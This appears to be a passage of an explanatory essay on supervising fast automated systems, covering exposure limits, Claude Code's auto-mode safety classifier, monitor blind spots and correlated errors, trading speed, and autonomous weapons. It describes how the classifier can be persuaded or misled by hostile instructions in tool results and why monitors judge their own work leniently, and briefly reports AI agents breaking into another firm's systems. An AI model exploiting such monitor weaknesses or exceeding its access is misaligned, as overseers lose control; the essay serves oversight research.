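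Scope limits are weak against combinations of permitted acts. An agent that may read customer files and send email can leak the files, though each permission looks harmless on its own. To prevent this, the person who writes the limits has to consider pairs and sequences of permissions, and even ten permissions make 45 pairs.

A rate limit, such as ten orders a second or one email a minute, slows the damage and gives people longer to notice it, but it doesn't cap the total. A program limited to one $10,000 order a second can still place $234 million of orders in a six-and-a-half-hour trading day.

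Size limits apply to one action at a time. They work well against typing errors and misplaced decimal points, such as when somebody means to buy 1,000 shares and orders a million. But they don't limit repetition, so a program that may not place an order above $10,000 can still place a thousand orders of $10,000 each.

A limit on total exposure, the most the machine may have at risk at once, covers both gaps. It is harder to build than the others because the software must count every action across every channel before allowing the next. It can also stop the machine at a bad moment. If a trader buys shares and plans to offset the risk by selling others, a cap that blocks the second order leaves the firm with more risk than before. Designers can deal with this by allowing orders that reduce total exposure.

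Area and duration limits matter most for weapons. An area limit keeps a drone away from a town, provided that its navigation works and nobody is jamming it. The limit doesn't protect anyone inside the boundary, and civilians can walk into the area after the commander has drawn it. A duration limit leaves less time for this to happen. It also shrinks the area the drone can reach, and cutting the flight time to a fifth cuts that area to a twenty-fifth. A drone that flies at 100 kilometres an hour for 30 minutes can reach any point within 50 kilometres, an area of about 7,900 square kilometres. If it may fly for only six minutes, the radius falls to ten kilometres and the area to about 310 square kilometres.

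Limiting an agent to reversible acts works differently, because it gives people more time before an act causes harm instead of reducing the number of acts. The agent may move files to a recycle bin but not erase them, or draft a payment that the bank holds until the next day. This is probably the most useful limit for office work, where people can discover mistakes hours later and still undo them. It works only if someone checks before the bin is emptied or the payment goes out, and if the act is as reversible as it seems. A firm that sells shares by mistake can buy them back, but at the new price, so it may still lose money. If an agent sends a document to a stranger who reads it, nobody can undo the disclosure.

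### How to choose the size of a limit

Suppose that a machine performs *r* acts a second, that each act adds at most *e* to the exposure, and that people need *T* seconds to notice a fault and stop the machine. In that time the machine performs *r* × *T* acts. The worst exposure before anyone can intervene is therefore

acts per second × exposure per act × response time.

A trading program that sends 100 orders a second of $10,000 each adds $1 million of exposure every second. If the staff need five minutes to realise that something is wrong and shut the program down, the firm can end up with $300 million at risk. A cap of $20 million on total exposure stops the same program after 20 seconds. The staff may still take five minutes to respond, but the exposure stays at $20 million.

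The best argument for limits on fast machines is that, without a cap, the damage depends on how quickly people react. A cap fixes the maximum exposure, so their reaction time affects only how long the business stands idle.

A manager can also use the formula in reverse. If the firm can afford to have $20 million at risk and its people need 300 seconds to respond, the program may add no more than about $67,000 a second. The firm could meet that limit by sending six $10,000 orders a second instead of 100, or by sending 100 orders a second of about $660 each. If it can accept neither, its people would have to respond within 20 seconds, which no staff could promise for an unfamiliar fault. Trading firms tend to prefer a total cap because it lets them keep their speed.

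The cap needs a margin, because the software that counts exposure may lag behind the software that trades. With a lag of half a second, 50 more orders get through and the exposure overshoots by $500,000. To be sure of staying under $20 million, the firm should set the cap at $19.5 million.

The calculation also matters for slower machines, because they can run while their supervisors are asleep. Suppose an agent acts every ten seconds, a thousand times slower than the trading program, and can change up to 500 customer records at a time. If it goes wrong in the evening and nobody looks for eight hours, it can damage 1.44 million records. At that rate, a limit of 10,000 changed records would stop it after 20 actions, or a little over three minutes.

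### Where the calculation fails

The formula assumes that harm accumulates in small steps, but some single acts are catastrophic, such as firing at an airliner or publishing the password to a hospital's network. Capping the number of such acts is useless, because any cap above zero permits a catastrophe. Defenders of advance limits answer that these acts should lie outside the machine's scope, so that it has to ask a person first. This is sensible, but in saying it they concede a good deal to supporters of action-level oversight. It also requires someone to recognise the catastrophic acts beforehand. A command that deletes a database is easy to block, but an ordinary-looking edit to a configuration file may have the same effect.

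The number in the formula may also measure the wrong thing, because exposure is different from loss. A firm that bought $20 million of shares loses $1 million if they fall by 5 per cent. A firm that sold borrowed shares can lose more than their original value, because it must buy them back and their price has no ceiling. The choice between net and gross exposure matters as well. Suppose a faulty program buys 200 shares at $50.10 and sells them at $50.00, 50 times a second. Each pair of orders loses $20, so the firm loses $1,000 a second, or $300,000 in five minutes. A cap on net exposure never stops the program, because net exposure returns to zero after every pair.

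A careful risk manager would set separate limits on quantities such as net exposure, gross volume and realised loss. A faulty trading program could then hit the loss limit without coming near the net exposure limit. This works well where harm can be measured in money. It works less well for weapons, because a limit on the number of shots doesn't control who is hit, or for an agent that leaks records, because one psychiatric file may matter more than 10,000 delivery addresses.

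Limits on single machines can also fail when many machines act together. If fifty firms each run a program with a cap of $20 million, every program can stay within its limit while together they sell $1 billion of shares into a falling market. People who study the flash crash of 2010 worry about something like this. The danger would be smaller if the programs failed independently. If each had a 1 per cent chance of failing on a given day, independent failures would practically never hit all fifty at once. But if all fifty rely on the same model and the fault is in the model, they fail together on two or three trading days a year. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* identifies this danger for institutions that depend on shared models, infrastructure or decision pipelines.

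Defenders reply that someone should set a limit at a point that all the machines' actions pass through. The Market Access Rule does this on a small scale by requiring a broker to add up all of a customer's orders and all of its own. Exchanges do it on a larger scale with circuit breakers. The reply is convincing for markets, where every order has to pass through a broker and an exchange that can refuse it. Software agents that different companies run on the open internet pass through no such point, and nobody has the authority to limit what they do in total.

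## The case for letting machines supervise machines

A cap of 10,000 changed records applies equally to a clean-up the user asked for and a mistaken deletion. Someone who read the user's request could tell them apart, but nobody can follow 30,000 agents at once. Supporters of automated monitors argue that software should do this reading, because only software can check the agents as fast as they act. People would design the monitor, handle the cases it can't settle and audit samples of its work.

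The sociologist Amitai Etzioni and his son Oren, a computer scientist, made an early version of the argument. In *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values* (2016), they pointed out that a learning system keeps changing after its release, and that "no mortal can monitor these changes, let alone in real time". They proposed "AI Guardians", programs that check whether other programs have strayed from their designers' guidelines and correct those that have. In *Keeping AI Legal*, they added that auditors, inspectors and police can't enforce the law on such systems without help from similar programs.

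AI companies now say much the same. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published after the company's agents broke into another firm's systems in July, called for safeguards that "operate at the speed of the AI agents themselves". Suppose an agent acts every ten seconds and a monitor needs two seconds to check each action. If the agent waits for each check, the work takes a fifth longer, but no action goes ahead unchecked. A firm that doubles its agents can also double its monitors the same day, which it can't do with trained reviewers.

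### How auto mode decides

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, a program that lets a Claude model edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer. It used to ask the user before most of these actions. On 24 March 2026 Anthropic launched an alternative called auto mode, in which a separate model checks the actions (Willison, 2026, *Auto mode for Claude Code*). Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* presented it as a middle path between approving everything and skipping the checks. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) argued that users who approve 97 per cent of prompts are often clicking by reflex.

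Anthropic's documentation describes a fixed sequence of steps that each action goes through. With a few exceptions, the first step that applies determines the outcome.

1. The software looks for a permission rule that the user or the employer has written. A "deny" rule blocks the action, an "ask" rule puts the question to a person, and an "allow" rule lets the action run. Auto mode ignores allow rules so broad that they would let the agent run any code it liked.
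2. If no rule applies, the agent may read files and edit those in its working folder without further checks, apart from certain protected files.
3. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, a second AI model that approves or blocks the action before it runs.
4. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and usually tries a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the user has to approve actions by hand. Approving the action in question switches auto mode back on.

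The classifier mainly checks whether the user authorised this particular action, which is a stricter test than whether the action would help with the job. A request to "force-push this branch" authorises a force-push, a command that overwrites the shared history of a project's code, but a request to "clean up the repo" doesn't. The classifier reads the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of most commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent could persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and that the results may include hostile instructions from files and web pages. Separate software scans these results and warns the agent about anything suspicious.

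Anthropic calls a block a soft denial if a clear request from the user can lift it, and a hard denial if not. Releasing new code to a live service is a soft denial, so the user can allow it by naming that exact action. The built-in hard denial covers data exfiltration, which means sending code, passwords or other private data to an outside destination. The classifier is designed never to approve this, whatever the user writes, so a user who wants it done has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

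If the classifier returns no verdict, for example because it has crashed, the action doesn't run, which is sensible. But the return to manual approval works only if somebody is at the keyboard. When an unattended agent reaches the limit of three or twenty blocks, the blocked action still doesn't run, but the agent keeps working. An earlier version ended the session at that point, which was safer for a firm that leaves agents running overnight, though it must have cut short many harmless jobs.

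### What people still decide

In auto mode, software oversees individual actions while people oversee policy. People choose the task, decide which code repositories, websites and internal services the classifier should trust, and write the rules for which actions always need a person's approval and which must never run. They can review blocked actions and let the agent retry one. Anthropic warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

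The classifier will enforce an instruction such as "don't push" if a user types it into the conversation, but Claude Code may drop the instruction when it condenses a long conversation. Anthropic therefore tells users who want a firm guarantee to write a deny rule.

OpenAI also hopes to take people out of some urgent decisions. Its staff must now pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, and the company eventually wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures" for severe cases.

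Auditing random samples can reveal a monitor's common faults, but it is a poor way to find rare ones. Suppose auditors read 300 randomly chosen actions that a monitor allowed and find nothing harmful. By a standard statistical rule, they can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate of harmful actions is below about three divided by the sample size, or 1 per cent. An agent that performs 2,880 actions a day could therefore still do harm nearly 29 times a day. To lower that bound to one harmful action a day, the auditors would have to read 8,640 actions, which is everything the agent does in three days. Finding rare faults calls for planted test cases, which *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes for human reviewers.

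### Relays on the power grid

Electrical engineers have let machines make urgent safety decisions for about a century. A protective relay measures the current and voltage on a power line and, if it detects a fault such as a short circuit, triggers a circuit breaker to disconnect the line without an operator's approval. On high-voltage lines, the whole process often takes about a tenth of a second.

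Engineers choose the settings beforehand, such as how much current counts as a fault and how long the relay should wait. The delay lets a breaker closer to the fault open first, which keeps the power on for more customers (University of Utah lecture notes). The relay must also ignore harmless surges, such as the one when a transformer is switched on. Standard formulas don't cover every line, and *Transmission Line Setting Calculations* (Thompson, Heidfeld and Oakes, 2021) is a guide for engineers who have to go beyond them.

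A relay can fail by missing a fault or by disconnecting a healthy line, and reducing one risk tends to increase the other. Suppose two relays each miss 1 per cent of faults and react wrongly to 1 per cent of harmless disturbances, and their errors are independent. If either relay can open the breaker, the pair misses only one fault in 10,000 but reacts wrongly to about 2 per cent of harmless disturbances. If both must agree, the two error rates swap. Utilities sometimes make relays more sensitive after a missed fault, then less sensitive after a needless disconnection.

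A needless disconnection can do more harm than a missed one. On 9 November 1965 a relay near Niagara Falls cut off a healthy line because the load had grown past a limit engineers had set two years earlier. The power shifted to neighbouring lines, which then disconnected too, and about 30 million people in the United States and Canada lost electricity.

Relays show that people can sensibly let a machine act without approval, but they are weaker evidence that an AI classifier deserves the same trust. A relay responds to a short circuit by measuring electrical quantities, and engineers understand the physics. A classifier may have to judge whether a user meant "clean up" to include the shared files, which no instrument can measure.

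### Who checks the checker

If people need an automated monitor because they can't keep up with an agent, they can't keep up with the monitor's verdicts either. Adding a second monitor to watch the first leaves the same problem, because people can't keep up with the second monitor's verdicts.

The Etzionis answered that people should have the final say over every guardian and that each should have an off switch. They added that a guardian can be simpler than the system it guards, as a household circuit breaker is far simpler than the wiring and appliances it protects. That answer works for circuit breakers but doesn't help much with auto mode, whose classifier is a large language model that nobody can verify by inspecting its parts.

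People don't have to check the monitor while it is working. They can test it on recorded actions whose right verdicts they already know, and take weeks to study the results. Outsiders can do this too. Anthropic had Apollo Research, a British AI safety firm, test the classifier on attacks that Anthropic itself hadn't seen. The last checkers in the chain are then people, who measure error rates at their own speed.

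This works only if the test resembles real use, and some tests don't. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten language models to rate actions for correctness or risk. The models rated an action more leniently when the conversation made it look like their own earlier work than when the same action appeared in a fresh conversation. In one coding test, the chance that a model rated working code above broken code fell from 99 per cent in a fresh conversation to 89 per cent when the model wrote and rated the code in the same reply. The effect was much weaker for code that someone else had written, and developers often test monitors on such code. A monitor that judges its own work can therefore do worse in use than it did in the test.

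A developer can easily fix this by sending each action to the monitor in a new conversation. Auto mode takes a similar approach, using a separate model and withholding the agent's explanations from it.

### Errors in common

Even in a fresh conversation, a monitor built like the agent may overlook the same things. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far language models' mistakes overlap. Two models that each answer 90 per cent of questions correctly will both be right or both be wrong on 82 per cent of them by chance alone (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). An older measure calculates the fraction of the remaining 18 percentage points on which the models also match. If they match on 91 per cent of questions in total, the score is 9 ÷ 18, or 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined this measure to count different wrong answers as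 disagreement and to take account of each model's confidence.

Nine models then marked the answers of other models. All nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy. One judge from the Chinese Qwen family marked 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, and 67 per cent of those from a Llama model made by Meta. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, the smaller Qwen model had scored 41 per cent and the Llama model 51. The study also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve, which makes it less likely that progress will solve the problem.

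Buying the monitor from another company offers only limited protection against shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer share more errors, but that accurate models tend to share errors whoever developed them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions, and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Some answers had probably leaked into the training data, which may have affected the result. These studies used exams and forecasts, so they didn't measure how often two monitors would miss the same dangerous command.

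The difference matters a great deal for a system with several layers. If two monitors each miss 10 per cent of dangerous actions and their errors are independent, one dangerous action in 100 gets past both. If the second monitor misses half of what the first one misses, five in 100 get through. A firm can check which is closer to the truth by testing both monitors on the same planted dangerous actions and counting how many both miss.

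Supporters also recommend combining layers that work in different ways. A deny rule that matches the text of a command has gaps, but it can't misjudge the user's intention because it relies only on the text. A spending cap likewise applies however reasonable a purchase looks. Anthropic's design already combines fixed rules with a classifier and a scanner for hostile text, which seems a sounder basis for trust than using three similar language models.

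Complete independence can make a monitor less effective, however. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes an observer with access to a model's internal workings, trained to answer questions about that model's behaviour. The observer did substantially better than outside models trained on the same data. A developer might therefore want one monitor with access to the agent's internal workings and another that has as little in common with the agent as possible.

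### The cost of a false alarm

Drivers have complained about automatic emergency brakes that stop the car for no good reason, and the Etzionis noted that such stops can endanger the cars behind. False alarms do less harm with a coding agent. When auto mode blocks a harmless command, the agent usually loses one attempt and finds another way, so Anthropic can tolerate some mistaken blocks.

Anthropic chose to reduce how often its classifier wrongly blocks actions. The classifier first applies a quick filter that leans towards blocking, then reconsiders only the flagged actions more carefully. In Anthropic's early tests, this second check cut wrongly blocked actions from 8.5 to 0.4 per cent but raised missed dangerous ones from 6.6 to 17 per cent.

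Even with a false-alarm rate of 0.4 per cent, false alarms can far outnumber genuine ones when danger is rare. If ten in every 10,000 actions are dangerous, a monitor with those final error rates catches about eight of them and wrongly blocks about 40 harmless ones. If every alarm went to a person, five in six would waste their time, and approval fatigue could set in again among the people who handle the exceptions.

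## The case for slowing the machine down or not using it

Approving each act, setting limits in advance and adding automated monitors are all ways of coping with a machine that runs faster than people can follow. Some critics argue that the speed is itself a choice, because the machine's builders chose to make it that fast, its operators chose to switch it on, and either could have decided otherwise. These critics conclude that if nobody can control the machine at its working speed, its owner should run it more slowly or leave it off.

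Wiener's driver, who hit the wall at 30 metres a second, could have avoided it by halving his speed. At 15 metres a second, with the same reactions and brakes, he would cover 22.5 metres before braking and about 16 while braking, so he would stop just short of a wall that comes into view at 40 metres.

Slowing the machine down also reduces the number of acts people must review. A firm that needs three reviewers to check its agent's 2,880 acts a day, but has only one, could cut the agent to 960 acts, which leaves 30 seconds for each review. If a proper review takes five minutes, the limit falls to 96 acts a day, a thirtieth of the agent's original output. The firm may then decide that the agent isn't worth having. Supporters of this view consider that a good result, because the firm has taken into account what control requires instead of leaving other people to bear the risk.

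### Justifying the tool before appointing a supervisor

A human check that doesn't work can be worse than none, because it makes a bad tool look acceptable. Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, makes this argument about software used by courts, police forces and welfare agencies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, fourteen stress the official's discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely. All of them rely on action-level oversight, in which the safeguard is a person's judgement at the moment of decision.

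Most of the research Green reviewed suggests that people oversee software badly. Police in London who used live face recognition believed its matches about three times as often as they should have. American judges often reject the advice of risk-assessment software, but many do so to detain people it would release. Explaining how software reached an answer can increase people's trust in wrong answers. But child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their software's errors.

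Green also objects, as Elish does, that the supervisor protects whoever bought the tool from blame. Detroit police arrested an innocent man because of a false face-recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed the officers, and the police chief blamed sloppy detective work, although he had said that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Blaming the officers let the chief and the companies avoid explaining why the police had such a system at all.

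Green wants agencies to answer that question first. An agency would have to explain in writing why an algorithm is appropriate before adopting it. Some uses would be banned however accurate the algorithm became. For the rest, the agency would consider how much individual judgement the decision needs and how far tests justify trusting the algorithm. A well-tested algorithm could run largely alone on decisions that need little judgement. If a decision needs a lot of judgement and the algorithm is poor, people should decide without it. An agency that planned to rely on a human supervisor would have to show by experiment that supervisors can catch the algorithm's errors. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan, much as the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, votes on surveillance equipment.

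A judge can spend an hour with a risk score and still misuse it. Green's evidence is a better argument for rejecting a machine than for slowing it down, because more time may not improve the supervision. But it doesn't count against every fast machine. A protective relay on a power line, for example, would probably pass his test, because its task is narrow and needs no discretion, and people have a century of experience with it.

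In 2019, the philosopher John Zerilli and three colleagues proposed a stricter condition for high-stakes decisions. They reasoned that supervisors stay alert when a tool is poor, and that their lapses hardly matter when it is nearly perfect. The dangerous tools are in between, because they work well enough that people trust them more than they should. Zerilli and his colleagues concluded that people should generally not use such a tool for a safety-critical decision unless it makes considerably fewer errors than a competent expert.

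Suppose an expert gets 2 per cent of cases wrong and a tool gets 3 per cent wrong. If the expert only supervises the tool, grows bored and catches one error in ten, the pair gets 2.7 per cent wrong, which is worse than the expert alone. If the tool gets only 0.5 per cent wrong, the pair does better than the expert alone even if the expert catches no errors.

However, an organisation can hand over only the parts of a decision that the machine clearly does better, and leave the person enough real work to stay engaged. Zerilli and his colleagues also allow some weaker tools, with great caution, if they supply information that people lack. In practice, the error rates are hard to measure. A hospital can compare software with doctors on thousands of old scans, but an army has no way to run that comparison between a weapon and its soldiers in a future war.

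### Two ways to slow a market

Stock markets offer a test of whether slowing down is practical, because speed earns traders money and an exchange can change the rules for all of them. Most exchanges trade continuously, processing orders one at a time as they arrive. Suppose a market maker, a firm that constantly offers to buy and sell, is offering a share at $50.00 when news makes it worth $50.05. The market maker hurries to withdraw its offer while other firms hurry to accept it. They all have the same news, and whoever's message arrives first gains or saves five cents a share.

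Economists call this latency arbitrage, and it makes tiny differences in speed valuable. In 2010 a company finished a private cable between Chicago and the New York area that cut about three milliseconds from the round trip. *The Need for (Trading) Speed* (Romero, 2015) puts its cost at $300 million.

*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) proposed ending the race by replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. The exchange would collect orders for a short fixed interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then match them all at once at a single price. Suppose three buyers offer $50.10, $50.06 and $50.02 for 100 shares each, and three sellers ask $50.00, $50.04 and $50.08 for the same amount. The two highest bidders can trade with the two cheapest sellers at any price between $50.04 and $50.06, so the exchange might set it at $50.05. The sequence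 in which the six orders arrived doesn't affect who trades or at what price.

If trades were made in batch auctions held every tenth of a second, a trader who is 10 microseconds faster than everyone else would benefit only if the news arrived in the last 10 microseconds of the interval. The chance of that is one in 10,000. Otherwise, the market maker has time to withdraw its old offer. If it leaves the offer in place, the firms that want the shares have to outbid one another, and the gain goes to the seller. In a letter to the US futures regulator, Budish and colleagues added that batch auctions would probably make small flash crashes less likely, because continuous trading rests on the false assumption that computers are infinitely fast.

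IEX, a US stock exchange, uses a delay instead. It sends incoming orders through a coil of optical fibre about 60 kilometres long, which delays them by 350 microseconds. IEX's own computers receive prices from other exchanges without this delay, so they can update "pegged" orders, whose prices follow the wider market, before a fast trader can trade against them at the old price. Delaying everything equally would achieve nothing, because the fastest trader would still arrive first. Ordinary fixed-price orders don't get this protection, so IEX removes the reward for being first from only part of its trading.

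Neither method gives a person time to review an order. A tenth of a second is less than half the time a person takes to press a button in response to a signal they expect, and 350 microseconds is about a seven-hundredth of that time. The designers wanted cheaper and fairer trading rather than human supervision, so this isn't a failure on their part. But a market slowed enough to end a race between computers can still be far too fast for people to review orders.

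### What the trading race costs

When trading firms race for the same offer, ordinary market records show who won but not who lost, so it is hard to tell whether there was a race. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, solved this by using the messages that firms send to the exchange, which include failed attempts to trade or cancel. They had 2.2 billion messages from the London Stock Exchange, covering FTSE 350 shares on 43 trading days in 2015, according to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*. If several firms went for the same offer almost simultaneously and only some succeeded, the messages showed both the winners and the losers.

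Aquilina and colleagues found about one race a minute for each share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies, or about 500 per share in a trading day of eight and a half hours. Races most often lasted between 5 and 10 microseconds, and they made up about a fifth of all trading volume. Six firms together had more than 80 per cent of the wins and losses.

The average race was worth only about half a tick (a tick is the smallest amount by which a price can change). Aquilina and colleagues estimated that the races act like a tax of 0.5 basis points on all trading, or 50 pence on a trade of £10,000. Across the world's stock markets, that would come to about $5 billion a year. They also estimated that eliminating the races would reduce the cost of liquidity, roughly what investors pay to trade immediately, by 17 per cent. The London measurements are unusually direct, but the worldwide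 figure is an extrapolation from one exchange in one autumn. Eric Budish, who co-wrote the study, also co-wrote the batch-auction proposal, so he had an interest in finding that the races are expensive.

These figures help explain why no trading firm slows down alone. A firm that became ten times slower on its own would lose nearly every race, but if every firm did so, much the same firms would win much the same races, and all could save money on equipment. The firms need an exchange or a regulator to slow them all at once, and exchanges also compete with one another.

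### Taiwan switches to continuous trading

The Taiwan Stock Exchange used batch auctions for years, at intervals that were far longer than a tenth of a second but gradually shortened. Tseng (2024), in *Order Choices, Order Execution Quality, and Trading Volume*, studied the cuts from 25 to 20 seconds in July 2013 and from 10 to 5 seconds in December 2014. The exchange replaced the auctions with continuous trading on 23 March 2020.

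Researchers disagree about whether investors gained from the switch. Citadel Securities' *Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) reported that the number of shares on offer at the quoted prices more than doubled, and rose four- or fivefold for the most heavily traded stocks. It also found a smaller gap between buying and selling prices. Citadel Securities has a stake in the answer because it is a market maker that does much of its business in continuous markets. A later Taiwanese study of stock indices also found more liquidity and less volatility.

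Academic economists who analysed the switch came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They found that traders displayed fewer shares for sale and purchase, trading costs rose, and market makers lost more to better-informed or faster traders, as the theory of latency arbitrage predicts.

A simple before-and-after comparison is unreliable because Taiwan switched to continuous trading while markets around the world were falling as the pandemic spread. The main Taiwanese index lost 3.7 per cent on the first day of the new system, according to BloombergQuint's *Taiwan Rolls Out New Trading System at Precisely Wrong Time*. The academic economists tried to correct for this by subtracting the change in a comparison group that hadn't switched. That makes their result more convincing, but it still depends on the pandemic affecting both groups alike.

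Although the costs are disputed, Taiwan's stock exchange shows that a slow market can survive among fast ones. It was one of the world's 20 largest by trading value and, according to BloombergQuint, the only major one that ran such auctions throughout the day. Its managers nevertheless decided to trade as their rivals did. Even the old system left little room for human judgement, because it held an auction every five seconds, or about 3,200 a day for each share.

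### Flash war

An exchange can slow every trader who uses it, but no one has that power over armies. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, calls the danger a "flash war". Software would escalate the conflict before people could understand what was happening, as in a stock market flash crash. CNAS, where Scharre works, noted in a 2018 summary of his argument that battlefields, unlike markets, have no circuit breakers.

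Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, describe how such a war might start. Altmann, a physicist, and Sauer, a political scientist, both belong to a committee that campaigns for robot arms control. They imagine a political crisis in which two countries keep swarms of armed drones close to each other. A swarm that waits for a human decision may not survive an attack, so each side lets software respond within a fraction of a second. One side's software mistakes a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame and makes its swarm evade or fire. The other side's software treats that as an attack and responds, although neither government wanted to fight.

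Neither country could rule this out by testing, because it can't rehearse with the enemy's software. Each program may also behave sensibly when considered alone. Altmann and Sauer give the example of a biology textbook whose price reached $23.7 million on Amazon in 2011 because two sellers' pricing programs reacted to each other. One program set its price at 0.998 times the other's, and the other set its price at 1.27 times the first's, so each round raised both prices by about 27 per cent. At that rate a $100 book passes $23 million after 52 rounds, or less than two months at one round a day. One of the sellers eventually noticed, and nobody bought the book.

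During the Cold War, Soviet and American warning systems mistook sunlight on clouds for missiles and, on one occasion, a training tape for a real attack. People had time to check, since a ballistic missile takes between 10 and 30 minutes to arrive and a bomber takes hours. Stanislav Petrov's decision in 1983 depended on those minutes. Altmann and Sauer worry that armies will give up this safeguard to gain a tactical advantage.

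No flash war has ever happened, and the argument rests on analogies. The stock-market comparison works best for weapons that are already close together and can strike within seconds. It works less well for slow weapons, because a ship still takes days to arrive even if a program decides to send it in a millisecond. Altmann and Sauer also accept that this kind of escalation requires both sides to have similar weapons. Within those limits, though, the danger seems real, and people would have few chances to learn from mistakes.

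### Whether a slower defender loses

One objection to slowing weapons down is that a country that does so will lose to one that doesn't. If 100 drones attack over 100 seconds and an operator needs five seconds to approve each shot, she can fire at only 20 of them. Scharre said in a talk, Carnegie Council's *Army of None* (2018), that at least 30 countries have air-defence systems such as Patriot and Aegis, and that many of these have automatic modes because an attack could overwhelm the people operating them. But he added that ships' crews don't use that mode in peacetime. A navy can therefore use a slower mode for most of the year and accept the risks of speed only when it expects an attack.

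Rivalry can push states to let machines decide in more than self-defence. Bob Work, then the US deputy defence secretary, said in 2016 that the United States would let machines decide only where events move faster than people can react, as in cyber and electronic warfare. He conceded that a rival more willing to hand decisions to machines might force it to reconsider. Scharre raised the problem in a conversation with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, asking about rivals whose machines decide badly but faster.

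Armed forces don't always use autonomy when they can. In the 1980s the US Navy had a version of the Tomahawk missile that could search for Soviet ships by itself, but it withdrew the missile in the 1990s. People familiar with the weapon told Scharre that it made little sense to fire an expensive missile without knowing where the enemy was. That reason for restraint is weak because it applies only when a failed search wastes the weapon, and a drone that finds nothing can return and search again.

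Altmann and Sauer therefore want a binding ban, which the treaty talks in Geneva have so far failed to produce. They admit that a ban would be hard to verify, because a remotely controlled drone and an autonomous one may look identical. The difference can be a single software setting, which a government could change back minutes after an inspection. They propose putting a sealed recorder in every relevant weapon to log sensor data and human commands. If another state suspected cheating, inspectors could demand the log. This might deter a government that expects to face an inquiry, but it would do little to restrain one that thinks it is about to lose a war.

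*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* proposes a more modest step, an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modeled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union signed that agreement in 1972 to keep encounters between their navies from turning into battles. Under the new agreement, governments would share information about the AI systems they deploy, so that they would be less likely to mistake an accident for an attack. The machines would run as fast as before, but people might have a better chance of preventing a second round of fighting.

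### Nuclear launch decisions

Rival states have already agreed to keep people in charge of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to maintain human control over all actions critical to informing and carrying out such decisions. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision itself, and the US Congress endorsed the principle a month later in its annual defence act.

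These pledges are political statements, not legally binding treaties, and none provides for inspections. Biden, who made the joint statement with Xi, has since left office. Russia joined neither the 2022 promise nor the 2024 statement. Still, the pledges show that governments don't automatically hand a decision to a machine because it is faster.

Nuclear powers can accept a slower decision partly because of how they have built their forces. A country with missiles on hidden submarines can still retaliate after an attack, so it doesn't lose its deterrent by taking an hour to think. Missiles in fixed silos are more vulnerable, and a president who fears losing them may have only minutes to decide. The ship under attack can't wait for the missile to hit and respond afterwards. The nuclear pledges therefore suggest that states can decide slowly if their forces can survive the delay, but they don't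 refute the argument for automatic air defence.

Keeping drone swarms farther apart could also give people more time to react. Two swarms that start one kilometre apart and close at a combined 100 metres a second meet in ten seconds. If they start 100 kilometres apart, they need almost 17 minutes, about as long as some Cold War officers had to check a false alarm. Altmann and Sauer mention limits on contact between swarms as one alternative to a ban, but doubt that states would accept the loss of military power. A rule on distance would at least be easier to check than a rule on software, because radar and satellites can find large drones, although small ones in the back of a lorry would be hard to detect.

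## Can a supervisor stop an automated air defence in time?

A warship can't gain time by detecting a low-flying missile from far away, because the curve of the Earth hides the missile until it is close. A radar 20 metres above the water first detects a missile three metres above the waves at about 25 kilometres. The missile arrives about 83 seconds later if it travels at 300 metres a second, or about 28 seconds later at 900 metres a second.

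The crew can't spend all of those seconds deciding. Suppose the ship needs to destroy the missile at least five kilometres away, and its interceptor averages 800 metres a second. The interceptor takes a little over six seconds to fly five kilometres, and the slower missile covers almost two kilometres in that time. The crew must therefore fire by the time the missile is 6.9 kilometres away, about 60 seconds after it appears. Against the faster missile, they must fire by the time it is 10.6 kilometres away, only 16 seconds after it appears. If the radar takes five seconds to establish a reliable track, the crew has 55 seconds to decide against the slower missile and 11 against the faster one.

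A crew that wants time for a second shot has to fire the first one sooner, so a slow approval can leave time for only one. If the crew needs five seconds to see whether the first interceptor missed, it must launch that interceptor within 45 seconds after the slower missile appears. Against the faster missile, it would have to launch while the target was still 32 kilometres away and below the horizon.

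The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *47 Seconds From Hell* describes a proposal from the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington think tank, to let autonomous systems engage most threats between 10 and 40 nautical miles away without a human decision. A supersonic missile can cross that band in under a minute. The proposal is meant for massive barrages, in which a navy can't count on having time for several long-range shots at each missile.

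### How Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot share the work

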